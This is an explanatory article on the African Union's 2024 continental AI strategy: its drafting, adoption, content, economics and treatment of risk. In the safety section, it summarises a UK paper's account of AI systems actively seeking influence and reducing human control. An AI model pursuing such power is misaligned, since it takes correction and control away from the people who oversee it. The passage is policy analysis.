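# The African Union's 2024 Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy: Drafting, Adoption, Content and Reception

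## Who drafted the strategy, and how was it adopted?

The African Union (AU) Commission, the organisation's secretariat in Addis Ababa, drafted the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in 2024 with help from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Ministers from the member states approved it at a meeting in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July 2024. All 55 African countries belong to the AU, and the strategy gives their governments common advice on how to use artificial intelligence (AI) for development, which capabilities to build and how to limit the harm AI can do. Its stated purpose is to further Agenda 2063, the AU's fifty-year development plan.

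### Legal status

The AU's Executive Council, in which ministers, usually foreign ministers, represent the member states, endorsed the strategy in one line of decision EX.CL/Dec.1268(XLV), which appears in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024) from the Accra session. The decision uses the word "endorses", though AU officials also write "adopted". The strategy needed no ratification because it is not a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, which can take a long time in the AU. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, which covers cybersecurity and personal data, in 2014, and member states avoided ratifying it for ten years, according to Yilma and Wodajo (2025) in *Strategy as Governance*, an introduction to a journal's special section on African AI policy.

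The Council attached limits to this endorsement. The decision deals with the reports of several ministerial committees, and in opening paragraphs that apply to all of them, the Council recalled a moratorium on new AU bodies and offices and stressed that the decision "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications to the Union". The Council had used almost the same words in February 2024 about an earlier batch of committee reports, so the limits were not aimed at the AI strategy in particular. The strategy proposes new continental bodies, including an AI ethics board and an AI advisory board, but under these limits the endorsement neither created nor funded them.

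The Council used the word "requests" when addressing member states. The AU hopes each government will turn the continental text into its own policies or laws, a process it calls domestication. In her foreword to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU's Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy, urged governments to do this quickly. Domesticating a treaty ordinarily means passing legislation, but Yilma and Wodajo think the AU mainly expects each country to write a national AI strategy. They also point out that other passages recommend new or amended laws on data protection, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Governments have no treaty obligation to do any of this.

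### The development agency's draft

The African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD), which runs AU development programmes, had spent well over a year on a continental AI strategy before the Commission began writing. It worked with the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), a group of experts whom the chairperson of the Commission first appointed in December 2016 to advise on how African economies could use new technologies.

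The agency and the panel brought African AI specialists together for a series of writing workshops, beginning in Dakar in May 2022. At the Kigali workshop of 27 February to 3 March 2023, the aim was to finish the draft, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023). The experts there discussed job losses, legal liability, competition and intellectual property law, and how to pay for AI projects. Member states were then to review and validate the text, and the heads of state were to launch it at the AU summit in January 2024.

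The agency called another meeting, in Addis Ababa on 7–11 August 2023, to complete the text left unfinished in Kigali. In its announcement, *Pioneering Africa's AI Future* (2023), AUDA-NEPAD promised a strategy covering legislation, regulation, ethics, policy and infrastructure. After the meeting, participants still described their text as the AU's future strategy. Charlette N'Guessan, a technology founder, said the strategy's objective was to guide member states in using AI for growth while keeping control of their data and limiting discrimination. Bhekani Mbuli, a consultant on the draft, stressed access for marginalised communities, and Chinasa Okolo, a specialist in AI governance, stressed education for young people. AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa* (2023) includes their remarks.

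The launch did not happen. On 14–15 February 2024, ahead of that year's summit, the Executive Council told the Commission to speed up the development of a continental AI strategy, which suggests that no finished strategy was ready for the heads of state. On 29 February, AUDA-NEPAD presented its work as a white paper and roadmap, although six months earlier the drafters had thought they were finishing the strategy itself. More than 50 experts had contributed, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa* (2024), and the agency asked outsiders for comments. Barbara Glover, a programme officer there, described the two years of work as preparation for a comprehensive strategy. In *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian funder that had supported the white paper,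 likewise presented it as a call for a continent-wide strategy.

No published account explains the change. AUDA-NEPAD gave no reason when it presented the white paper, and Yilma and Wodajo found it unclear whether the agency's draft was ever part of the process that Africa's ICT ministers had started in 2019. The most likely explanation is the mandate for the AI strategy, which the Executive Council gave to the Commission in the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees (STCs)* (2024). The same decision gives AUDA-NEPAD two digital tasks, one on cybersecurity training and one on the AU's data policy framework, and neither concerns AI strategy. Duplicated work was also a familiar complaint inside the AU. In July 2024 the Council repeated a two-year-old instruction for the Commission to set up a group to deal with overlaps among AU organs, agencies and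 departments. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show that anyone ordered AUDA-NEPAD to stand aside.

In February 2025 AUDA-NEPAD issued a revised roadmap for 2025–2030, with steps and dates for carrying out the Commission's strategy. The agency calls the roadmap a "complementary resource" to that strategy, but the imprint still reflects the earlier ambition for the document, beginning "This Continental Strategy is the product of" the expert panel.

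### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

The process that produced the strategy goes back to October 2019, when the AU's Specialised Technical Committee on Communication and ICT (here the ICT ministers' committee) met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt. Egypt had just taken the chair. Its minister, Amr Talaat, called for a group of African experts to work out a common approach to AI, according to the African Union's report of the meeting. The ministers agreed, but did not yet ask for a strategy. In the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019), they asked member states to set up a working group to study a common African stance on AI, a continent-wide framework for building skills and capacity, and a think tank to assess and recommend projects.

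The working group itself added the goal of an African AI strategy. DataGuidance's *African Bodies* reported that the group met in Cairo on 3–4 December 2019 and, on Egypt's proposal, discussed the strategy as one of its objectives. Delegates also compared the approaches of Algeria, Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and Uganda. Yilma and Wodajo, who note that Egypt chaired the group, date its first meeting to February 2021, but that was its first online meeting, which the trade magazine Intelligent CIO Africa lists after the Cairo session. The idea of a continental strategy was therefore under discussion more than two years before AUDA-NEPAD's first workshop.

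There was little public sign of progress until November 2023, when the ICT ministers met in Addis Ababa and approved a Conceptual Framework that set out the main elements of a strategy. At its 44th session in February 2024, the Executive Council endorsed the framework and told the Commission to expedite the strategy, together with a roadmap for implementing it. The strategy received final approval five months later.

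The Commission opened its work to the public for less than a week, in online sessions between 19 and 24 April 2024. It organised them around four themes:

- the opportunities AI offers for social, economic and cultural development
- the risks AI poses to Africa
- the foundations and capabilities African countries need
- coordination within Africa and cooperation with the rest of the world

Each session was to open with five minutes from a moderator, followed by half an hour from three or four panellists, an hour of audience questions and comments, and a ten-minute summary. People could also fill in an online form on each theme until 25 April, the day after the last session. The African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024) describes these arrangements but gives no attendance figures, and the AU does not appear to have published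 the written comments. It is therefore hard to say how many people took part, who they were, or what the drafters did with their suggestions.

The session on 24 April is documented in more detail. *Fostering Regional & International Cooperation and Multistakeholder Collaboration* (Gachungi, 2024), sent from UNESCO's liaison office in Addis Ababa, gives the programme. The moderator came from Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development on the continent. Of the four panellists, one worked for UNESCO, one for the UN Economic Commission for Africa and two for government ministries. Discussion questions included how to raise African participation in global talks on AI and how to fund the strategy. No panellist came from a company, university or campaign group, although anyone could join the audience.

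The Commission had a draft of about sixty pages, dated 9 May, two weeks after the 25 April deadline for comments. Work on it had almost certainly begun before the deadline, because the Commission had announced the consultations as a way of gathering input "into the draft", and people who were drafting the strategy had attended a dialogue with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in March. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) still shows signs of haste, such as a list of figures with word-processor error messages where page numbers should be.

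The Commission presented this draft at a validation workshop on Zoom on 9 and 10 May, in two sessions of two and a half hours each. The invitation, the African Union's *Validation Workshop of The Draft Continental Strategy On Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), went to a narrower group than the April one: officials and senior experts from member states, the regional economic communities (blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa), AU agencies and other regional organisations. One afternoon covered the context, the vision, and the benefits and risks of AI, and the other covered capabilities, cooperation, investment and the implementation plan.

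The ICT ministers' committee then held an extraordinary session, also online, from 11 to 13 June. More than 130 ministers and experts attended, and the ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). Lesotho's minister, Nthati Moorosi, who chaired the committee, asked that Africa's needs and contexts be considered in global efforts to address the AI alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The ministers also asked the AU to hold a continental summit on AI.

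Five weeks later the strategy reached the Executive Council in Accra. Abou-Zeid announced the council's approval to reporters on 19 July (Arthur-Mensah, 2024, *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*, Ghana News Agency). The African Union put the text on its website on 9 August.

### The drafters and UNESCO

The acknowledgments in the final text name the people responsible. Abou-Zeid led the work as commissioner. She oversaw Kamugisha Kazaura, the director of infrastructure and energy, and Waleed Hamdi, the head of the department's Information Society Division. Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, coordinated the technical team and was the contact for the May workshop.

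About forty other people contributed. They came from several departments of the Commission, the AU's human rights commission and police cooperation body, five regional economic communities, the African Development Bank, Smart Africa, the UN Economic Commission for Africa and the AI working group, which accounted for eleven of them. Two of the panellists from the 24 April session were among the contributors. Three outside experts, Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, are listed last, without affiliations. The Commission did not say who wrote which part.

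Three AUDA-NEPAD staff, Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam, are among the strategy's contributors, and the agency had a place on the task force that advised the Commission. But no one credited in the strategy, including these three, is among the panel members, secretariat staff and researchers whom AUDA-NEPAD credits in its 2025 roadmap. Judging by the credits, the people who had met in Dakar, Kigali and Addis Ababa did not write the Commission's text, though they may have influenced it through colleagues or their published work.

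UNESCO contributed more than the final text suggests. The African Union thanked it for "Technical and Financial support" in the May draft, but only for technical support in the July text. The invitation to the validation workshop also mentions both kinds of support. The Commission gave no reason for the change and named no sum in either version, so it is unclear how much of the drafting UNESCO paid for. Five UNESCO staff are listed as contributors. A UNESCO assistant director-general sat on the April panel, and UNESCO and the Commission were to open and close the May workshop together.

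Outside funding of this kind is common at the AU. At the session where it endorsed the strategy, the Executive Council also approved a $608 million budget for 2025, 58% of which was to come from international partners. The AUDA-NEPAD draft, the other attempt at an African AI strategy, also depended on a foreign backer, IDRC.

### The Global Digital Compact

The AU hurried mainly because of the United Nations' timetable. In 2024 UN members were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance, for adoption at the Summit of the Future in New York that September. The UN released a first draft in April, the same month the AU held its consultations.

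In its February decision, the Executive Council asked the Commission to write an African Digital Compact as a contribution to the UN's Global Digital Compact, and to convene the ICT ministers in the first half of the year to approve it. The African compact covers digital policy as a whole. AI is one of its ten pillars, and under that pillar it encourages member states to bring their AI policies and regulations into line with the AI strategy. The February decision tied only the African Digital Compact to the UN negotiations, and listed the AI strategy as a separate request, next to a cybersecurity strategy. By June, the AU was presenting both the African Digital Compact and the AI strategy to the press as Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact.

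At the opening of the Accra session, Commission chairperson Faki Mahamat (2024), in *Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*, mentioned the AI strategy only when discussing preparations for the UN summit. He told the ministers that the two texts, once adopted, would serve as "advocacy instruments" for the common African position in the negotiations.

The Council asked member states to support the implementation of the AI strategy and the African Digital Compact, and to have their diplomats at the UN argue for the Compact's recommendations. It also asked them to take an active part in global negotiations on AI governance, promote the AI strategy there, and ensure access to energy so that digital change could reach everyone. It tasked the Commission with holding an African conference on AI in 2025, developing AI strategies for critical sectors such as education, agriculture and health, and sending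 both texts to the UN Secretary-General. It called on development banks, other partners and private companies to raise funding.

Yilma and Wodajo conclude from the speech and the decision that the AU's overriding aim was advocacy at the UN, and that the strategy can hardly count as an instrument for governing AI in Africa. Their summary of the decision omits the request about energy, and they connect the timetable with a process they call "rushed and opaque". Their argument explains the timing well. Without the September summit, it is hard to see why a project that had drifted since 2019 went from public consultation to approval in three months. But the argument goes too far as an account of the strategy's whole purpose. The working group was discussing a continental strategy more than four years before the UN released its first draft, and a document meant only for a negotiation would not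 need sector strategies or development banks to pay for its implementation. The Council also instructed diplomats to argue from the African Digital Compact in the UN talks, rather than from the strategy.

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, committing themselves to an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. It is unclear whether the AU's texts influenced either commitment. Yilma and Wodajo doubt that an agreement covering so many other subjects left much room for a distinctively African position.

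## What does the strategy ask governments and the AU to do?

The AU wants each member state to write a national AI strategy, update its laws, and invest in the electricity, data, computers and skills AI depends on. It wants the Commission to coordinate this work, study the effects of AI on Africa and help raise money.

The executive summary divides the work into five focus areas: benefits (using AI for development); risks (limiting the harm AI does); capabilities (building up infrastructure, data, skills and research); cooperation; and investment. The body of the strategy adds governance as a sixth, which the summary includes under risks. The strategy sets out fifteen action areas under these focus areas. The table groups the action areas by chapter and gives one proposed action for each group.

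| Focus area | Action areas | One proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | AI rules and institutions | Public registers of the AI systems in use in each country, the people they affect, any incidents, and how to complain |
| Benefits | Public services; priority sectors; private companies; start-ups | A regional database of AI uses in government |
| Capabilities | Data and computing; media and information literacy; skills; research | Model AI curriculums for schools, universities and the workforce |
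| Risks | Ethical principles; safety and security standards | Impact assessments before and after the launch of an AI system |
| Investment | Public and private investment | A toolkit to help governments and companies invest in AI |
| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa; global AI governance; partnerships outside Africa | A regional instrument on moving data across borders for AI |

Many of the other actions are less specific. They involve raising awareness, sharing experience or doing more research, and most begin with a verb like "establish" or "support" without naming who should act.

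### Local First and the priority sectors

The strategy has eight guiding principles, including human rights, inclusion and transparency. The first, "Local First", means that Africans should develop and use AI mainly to address African problems in areas such as food security, health care, clean energy and water management. The AU emphasizes local talent and companies, and wants AI to respect local values and customs. It argues that applications from other regions are often poorly suited to African cultures and infrastructure. It also wants most investment to come from African governments and companies, so that the continent has its own AI capabilities.

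The AU also seeks foreign aid, technology from global companies and access to data from around the world. The shortages it describes leave it little choice but to look abroad. Africa had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, enough to meet about a tenth of the continent's demand. Power cuts are common in most African countries, and few universities have the processors that AI research needs. The AU proposes renewable energy for data centres and shared regional data pools, but it does not explain how a government should choose between a foreign product that works now and a local one that might work later.

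The strategy's top three sectors for AI are agriculture, health and education, followed by climate change. The AU chose agriculture because African economies depend on farming, and health and education because they feature in Agenda 2063 and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The list of core sectors varies somewhat within the document, with peace and security included in the strategic objectives and culture in the executive summary.

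Farmers in Africa already use AI tools on a small scale to identify crop diseases, predict prices and get expert advice or financial services. In health, the AU wants AI tools for infectious diseases, maternal and child health, and chronic illness. For climate change, it proposes early warning systems for floods, droughts and storms. Weather, climate and water hazards directly affected more than 110 million Africans in 2022 and caused over $8.5 billion in damage, yet the AU found few African uses of AI in this field. The strategy otherwise gives nearly the same advice for all three sectors, which is to designate a centre of excellence, collect examples of AI in use, share experience and raise awareness.

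The education chapter asks for more and is more cautious. The AU wants governments to weigh the "yet unproven" value of AI in education against urgent needs, and to check AI systems before schools use them. It also wants coding and logical thinking taught from primary school, and separate training for school dropouts and unemployed graduates. The AU's May draft also included detailed criteria for checking school AI systems, such as bias, accuracy and suitability for a child's age, along with a warning against "techno-solutionism" and a statement that AI cannot displace teachers. The Commission removed all of these, though the final text still warns that AI must not threaten teachers' rights.

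The Commission's advice for business became more specific between the May draft and the final text in July. In the draft, it mainly wanted companies to learn what AI could do. In the final text, it wants each country to match AI to its existing industries, such as clothing manufacture, food processing or tourism. It proposes surveying these industries and studying where Africa might compete in AI itself, for example in computer vision or language processing.

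### The governance plan

The strategy lists nine kinds of law that already bear on AI, including those on personal data, consumer protection, competition, cybersecurity and intellectual property. It first asks governments to make sure that these laws are in force and working, and then to consider whether to amend them to cover harm from AI. This is a sensible place to begin because many countries already have some of these laws, and the number of African countries with a data protection law more than doubled in the decade before the strategy. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, Akana and King'ori expect data protection and data governance laws to play a key role in regulating AI on the continent.

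Next, the strategy asks governments to look for gaps, with help from the AU and the regional economic communities. The AU suggests looking at protection for people who find work through online platforms, standards for AI that governments buy, and approval of AI as a medical device. It also wants rules on social media to follow international standards.

Each government should then write a national AI strategy that fits its development priorities, after openly consulting companies, academics, civil society and the public. The AU recommends that national councils prepare the strategies and oversee the development of AI rules.

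The strategy then calls for new institutions and tools. Independent bodies would oversee the use of AI, enforce standards as they emerge and give people a way to seek redress. Impact assessments, such as one UNESCO designed, would help officials judge how a system affects people in a particular society. At the continental level, the AU proposes an advisory board to do research and help policymakers, and an ethics board to review large AI research projects.

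Finally, the AU plans to offer model laws and regulations that states may adapt to their own needs. It favours risk-based rules, which are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm, but it does not define any risk categories. Because adoption is voluntary, two neighbouring countries could both follow the strategy and still have quite different rules. That would conflict with the AU's aim of also harmonising tax, intellectual property and market access so that an African start-up can sell its products across the continent.

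The final text cites the EU AI Act, Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and British AI regulation as examples of good practice. The governance chapter of the May draft cited no foreign laws as models, and the Commission did not explain why it added them. By July 2024 the EU had passed its act, but Canada's was still a bill, which never became law, and the United Kingdom had no general AI statute. The AU does not discuss which parts of the three would suit African regulators, many of whom have far less money and fewer staff.

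### Who must do what

The clearest division of labour is in a "Call for Action" that the Commission added to the executive summary after the May draft. It gives the Commission seven tasks:

- write a five-year implementation plan that allows for differences between countries
- conduct African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks
- hold policy discussions with governments and others
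- make AI part of the AU's development agenda and international partnerships
- hold a yearly conference on AI safety and set up an expert group on peace and security
- find new ways to finance AI
- make an inventory of African AI research centres and help them cooperate

The strategy gives member states more to do than the AU. It calls on them to write national strategies, declare AI a national priority, raise domestic funding, train and retain specialists, support start-ups, and develop rules for the safety and security of advanced AI. The AU asks private companies to invest and to help build African datasets and computing power. It asks foreign donors to support the priority sectors and the same basic capabilities.

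The final text also ties domestication more closely to national strategies. The May draft made member states responsible for domesticating the continental strategy "and" developing their own. In July the Commission changed "and" to "by", so a state domesticates the continental strategy by writing and carrying out a national one. This supports Yilma and Wodajo's view that the AU mainly expects strategies rather than legislation from its members.

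An annex to the final text lists only six countries with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya, South Africa and Uganda had addressed AI alongside other new technologies, and several more had begun work on policies. The AU promises to tailor its help to each country, because access to electricity, broadband, data and skills varies so much.

### Timetable and funding

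The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030, after preparatory work in 2024. In the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, governments and the AU should set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, train staff and look for money. The AU also planned to create the advisory board and choose centres of excellence in this phase. A review follows in 2027. The main projects, which would put AI to use, begin with the second phase in 2028, so they have at most three years, and less if the first phase is delayed.

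The AU plans to track progress with an index of each country's readiness for AI and a public website showing results. But the strategy has no numerical targets, and few of its actions have their own dates.

The Commission had meant the strategy to include targets, indicators, a schedule and costs. The African Union's May draft refers to an appendix containing them, but the appendix is missing, and the draft gives the total cost of the regional programmes as "ZZZ million", a placeholder. KICTANet's *Validation of the AU, AI continental strategy, May 9-10 2024* (2024), a notice from a Kenyan technology policy network, said the implementation plan would be filled in before the ICT ministers met in June. The text that the Executive Council endorsed in July has neither the appendix nor a cost. The first item in its Call for Action gives the Commission the job of writing a plan.

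The African Union intends to develop a financing strategy, set up a regional fund for responsible AI that would combine development, private and philanthropic money, and hold two forums on financing. The May draft scheduled the forums for early 2025 and 2027, but the final text allows them at any time between 2025 and 2030. No state has to contribute a set amount, and the Executive Council had stressed that its decision should have no financial implications for the AU. Any spending beyond the AU's existing budget therefore depends on voluntary funding from governments, donors and companies.

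### The economic case

To support its call for investment, the AU cites an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa by 2030, which it equates with 6% of African GDP. These figures are inconsistent. Elsewhere, the strategy puts the combined GDP of AU member states at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is 44% of that. For $1.5 trillion to be 6% of GDP in 2030, Africa's economy would have to reach $25 trillion, which would require growth of about 39% a year for six years.

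The AU attributes the estimate to *Sizing the prize*, a 2017 study by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. PwC expected AI to add $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030. Its summary of the results has no separate figure for Africa, only one for a "rest of world" group, which would gain $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP. According to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, this group combines Africa with Oceania and other Asian markets. The AU's 6% is probably this 5.6%, rounded up. PwC's percentage of a $3.4 trillion GDP is about $190 billion.

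The origin of the $1.5 trillion is less clear because the AU does not show its calculation. It may be roughly 10% of PwC's $15.7 trillion global total, since the AU also mentions, without a source, the growth that could come from "capturing just 10% of the global AI market". If so, the figure appears beside a percentage for a different group of countries. The AU also leaves out PwC's warning that developing countries would gain less because they would adopt AI more slowly.

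After the May draft, the Commission added a second estimate, for generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. The AU cites the consulting firm McKinsey for the claim that this technology could raise productivity by 40% and add $2.2–4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. McKinsey's 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, puts the range at $2.6–4.4 trillion. McKinsey's 40% is the top of its 15–40% estimate for how much generative AI would increase the economic impact of AI as a whole. For labour productivity, it estimated growth of 0.1–0.6% a year until 2040.

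The AU then assumes that Africa could capture 5% of the global gain, or $110–220 billion a year. McKinsey's actual range would give $130–220 billion, so the copying error makes little difference. The 5% share affects the result more, and the AU does not justify it. In the strategy's own figures, $15.7 trillion is 14% of world GDP, and Africa's share of the world economy works out at roughly 3%. Africa would therefore have to gain more from generative AI than its economic size suggests, although McKinsey expects automation to spread more slowly where wages are low. McKinsey also found that about three quarters of the value would come from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. Little of that work is done on the farms or in the clinics and schools that the AU prioritizes.

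Applying PwC's percentage to Africa gives a gain of roughly $200 billion, which would still be large, but such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. In a newer set of PwC scenarios, reported by the news site Our Today, AI adds between 1 and 15 percentage points to global GDP by 2035, depending partly on how far people trust the technology and how well it is governed. The AU acknowledges in the final text that evidence about AI's economic effects on Africa is lacking. It still concludes that the return on investment in AI is high, although nobody can calculate that return without knowing the cost.

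### Changes to institutions and rights

The Commission dropped two institutions proposed in the May draft. One was a regional AI observatory, which would have advised the AU and its members, trained policymakers and oversight bodies, and studied AI's social and economic effects. The final text gives most of this work to the advisory board but leaves out training for oversight bodies. The other was an African Alliance on AI, a political bloc that would have led Africa's part in global negotiations. The Commission replaced it with a "coordination mechanism" that brings together much the same governments and regional organisations, with the Commission in charge. It also replaced a proposal for visa-free travel for people with AI skills with a looser promise to make their movement easier. The Commission published no reasons for these changes.

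It also cut some of the language on rights. The executive summary of the African Union's May draft listed women, migrants, children, people with disabilities and ethnic minorities as groups at risk of discrimination by AI. The final summary has the same list without ethnic minorities. Mentions of racial stereotypes among the dangers of generative AI and freedom of expression among the benefits of AI were also removed.

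The draft summary also called for start-ups to carry out human rights due diligence, which means checking whether their products could violate people's rights and planning how to prevent it. The phrase appeared nowhere else in the draft, so it disappeared from the strategy when the Commission cut it from the summary.

The body of the final text still has substantial protections. The principle of inclusion rules out discrimination by AI on grounds including race, ethnic origin, sex, disability, language and political opinion. Another principle commits the AU to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and to international human rights law. The AU also still recommends impact assessments before and after a system's launch. Dropping due diligence is therefore the more serious change, because it was a duty for the companies that make AI products, while the principles do not make anyone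 responsible for checking.

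## How does the strategy treat AI risks and safety?

The AU is mainly concerned with what AI could do to African societies, such as spreading disinformation, displacing workers and eroding local cultures. It uses "safety" mainly to mean protection from intruders, criminals and propagandists. It gives almost no attention to AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.

### Four classes of risk

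The African Union sorts the main risks into four classes:

- **Environmental risks.** Data centres need large amounts of fresh water for cooling, which is a threat to regions where water is already scarce.
- **System-level risks.** A system trained on biased data can repeat and worsen existing discrimination.
- **Structural risks.** Automation may put people out of work and increase inequality.
- **Risks to African values.** AI systems may appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge.

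Despite its name, the last class also includes election manipulation and unlawful surveillance, which are dangers everywhere, and the risk that AI developed abroad will weaken national sovereignty.

These classes group risks by kind of harm, not by severity. The EU AI Act, by contrast, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for others that it considers high-risk. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) likewise contrasts the EU's classification with the AU's, which rests on the harm AI could do to African societies. An official could use the AU's classes as a checklist of what might go wrong with a hospital's diagnostic tool, such as bias, loss of privacy or lost jobs, but not to decide whether the tool needs stricter rules than a chatbot. The AU also plans an "African AI risk profile", but mentions it only in passing, as work for which its staff will need training.

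### What the AU means by safety

The AU considers an AI system safe and secure if unauthorised or malicious people cannot access it and it does not leak data. If a breach happens, someone must find it promptly, fix it and contain it.

Many specialists would call what the strategy defines as AI safety "AI security". *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers mainly at African institutions, distinguishes three terms. It defines AI safety as preventing any unintended harm from AI, from technical failures to large-scale social and economic damage. AI security is narrower and mostly means protecting models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference. Alignment, which the paper treats as a technical sub-field, means making systems pursue the goals people intend. The AU's definition of AI safety fits the paper's definition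 of AI security. Rachel Adams, one of the paper's lead authors, has the same name as one of the strategy's contributors.

The final text does not discuss alignment in this sense and never mentions misalignment or loss of control. The phrase "AI Alignment" appears only in the title of a table that matches uses of AI to the goals of Agenda 2063. Two passages come close. In the governance chapter, the AU warns that even systems "designed for the most legitimate purposes" can do harm. In a background section, it describes a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to keep AI under human control and make this a human rights principle. None of the strategy's proposed actions would carry out that resolution.

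The African Union's May draft had an annex on "strong" AI, meaning a system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks, and noted that no such system yet existed. The Commission moved the annex's general definition of AI into the final text's introduction and cut the part about strong AI.

At least one of the ministers who endorsed the strategy, Nthati Moorosi of Lesotho, knew of the alignment problem. She wanted work on alignment to consider African needs but did not say which ones, judging by the African Union's press release on the June 2024 meeting. Abou-Zeid told the same meeting that AI systems should reflect African languages, culture and history, so Moorosi may have been thinking more about whose values AI should follow than about whether people can control it. The final text does not discuss either question under the heading of alignment.

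### The British list of threats

The AU follows its definition with a list of digital, political and physical threats. A footnote gives the source, the UK government's 2023 *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, and much of the wording is the same. Both documents list cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images among the digital threats. Both also warn that synthetic media could erode democratic engagement and trust in government, and that physical risks will grow as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure.

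The AU added gender-based violence and illegal surveillance to the digital threats, and military systems to the physical ones. The British paper explicitly excludes military risks.

The omissions are larger. The AU's list leaves out the UK government's estimates of how likely the threats were, including its judgement that digital risks would be the most likely and the most damaging up to 2025. It also leaves out how criminals and terrorists might use generative AI, including for instructions on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It omits attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting their training data or hijacking their output, which would have suited a definition of safety based on keeping intruders out. The UK's warnings about relying on supply chains that a few firms control, and about unexpected risks from AI systems that are hard to predict, are also missing. Nor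 did the AU adopt the British definition of safety and security, which is much broader than its own and covers the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy" of the population.

The British analysis also contains no forecasts beyond 2025, the year the AU planned to start carrying out its strategy.

The paper was one part of a three-part report. Another part, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The discussion paper describes two ways people might lose control of AI. They might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too costly. Or advanced systems might actively seek influence and reduce human control. The discussion paper adds that experts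 disagree sharply about how likely this is, and that some think the subject distracts from present harms. The AU's footnote links to the discussion paper's annex, but the strategy uses nothing from the discussion paper's section on loss of control.

The UK government also describes discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In that broad sense, the AU strategy discusses one alignment problem at some length. It does not discuss AI systems pursuing their own goals or people gradually giving up control to AI.

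### War and existential risk

In a short passage on military AI, the AU discusses autonomous weapons and the wider use of AI in war. It warns that a complex AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and so help to cause one. For example, one government's system might forecast an attack by a neighbour, and the government might respond by moving troops to the border. The neighbour then puts its forces on alert, which seems to confirm the forecast, and both sides keep escalating although neither had planned to attack. This kind of false prediction is the strategy's clearest example of a grave accident caused by AI. It does not fit the AU's definition of safety, because nobody has broken into the system or stolen any data.

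The AU recommends further study, training for member states and a larger African role in global talks. It does not propose limits on these systems, such as requiring a person to approve a military response. This is cautious, given that AU officials had raised concerns in April 2024 about the lack of rules on lethal autonomous weapons, as Segun and colleagues report. They also find that very few African national AI strategies and policy guides deal with defence.

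The final strategy uses the phrase "existential risks" once, in a recommendation that the AU Commission lead Africa's part in global debates about AI governance and AI's "future planetary and existential risks". It does not explain what these risks are or how seriously the AU takes them. It treats them as a matter for diplomacy and assigns African regulators no tasks for addressing them.

### Proposed safety bodies and tools

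The most ambitious proposal is an independent AI Ethics Board for the continent. It would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. It is the only body in the strategy meant to examine such systems before anyone builds them.

The AU does not define "large-scale", for example by the computing power used in training or the number of people affected. It also does not say who would appoint the board, how to pay for it, whether researchers must apply, or whether the board could refuse permission. The reference to applications suggests that the board would resemble a research ethics committee, which works when a university or funder can insist on approval. A company training a model in California or Hangzhou would have no obvious reason to apply, even if millions of Africans later used the model.

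The other proposals are equally brief. One of them is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully.

| Proposal | Intended work | What the AU leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on peace and security | Assess AI's effects on peace and security; promote African participation in global talks | Its members, and whether armed forces must give it information |
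| Centre of excellence on safety and security | Analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure | Its host, staff and equipment, and whether it would test AI models |
| Annual safety and security conference | Exchange experience, build skills and discuss solutions | Who pays, and what happens to its conclusions |
| Public registers of AI systems | List systems in use, people affected, incidents and ways to complain | Who keeps them, and whether they cover private companies, police and armed forces |
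| Red-teaming and bounty contests | Encourage citizens to find bias and other high-risk problems | Who provides access and prizes, and whether developers must fix the problems |
| African-led research | Study short-, medium- and long-term risks through grants, fellowships and research chairs | The amount of money and the research questions |

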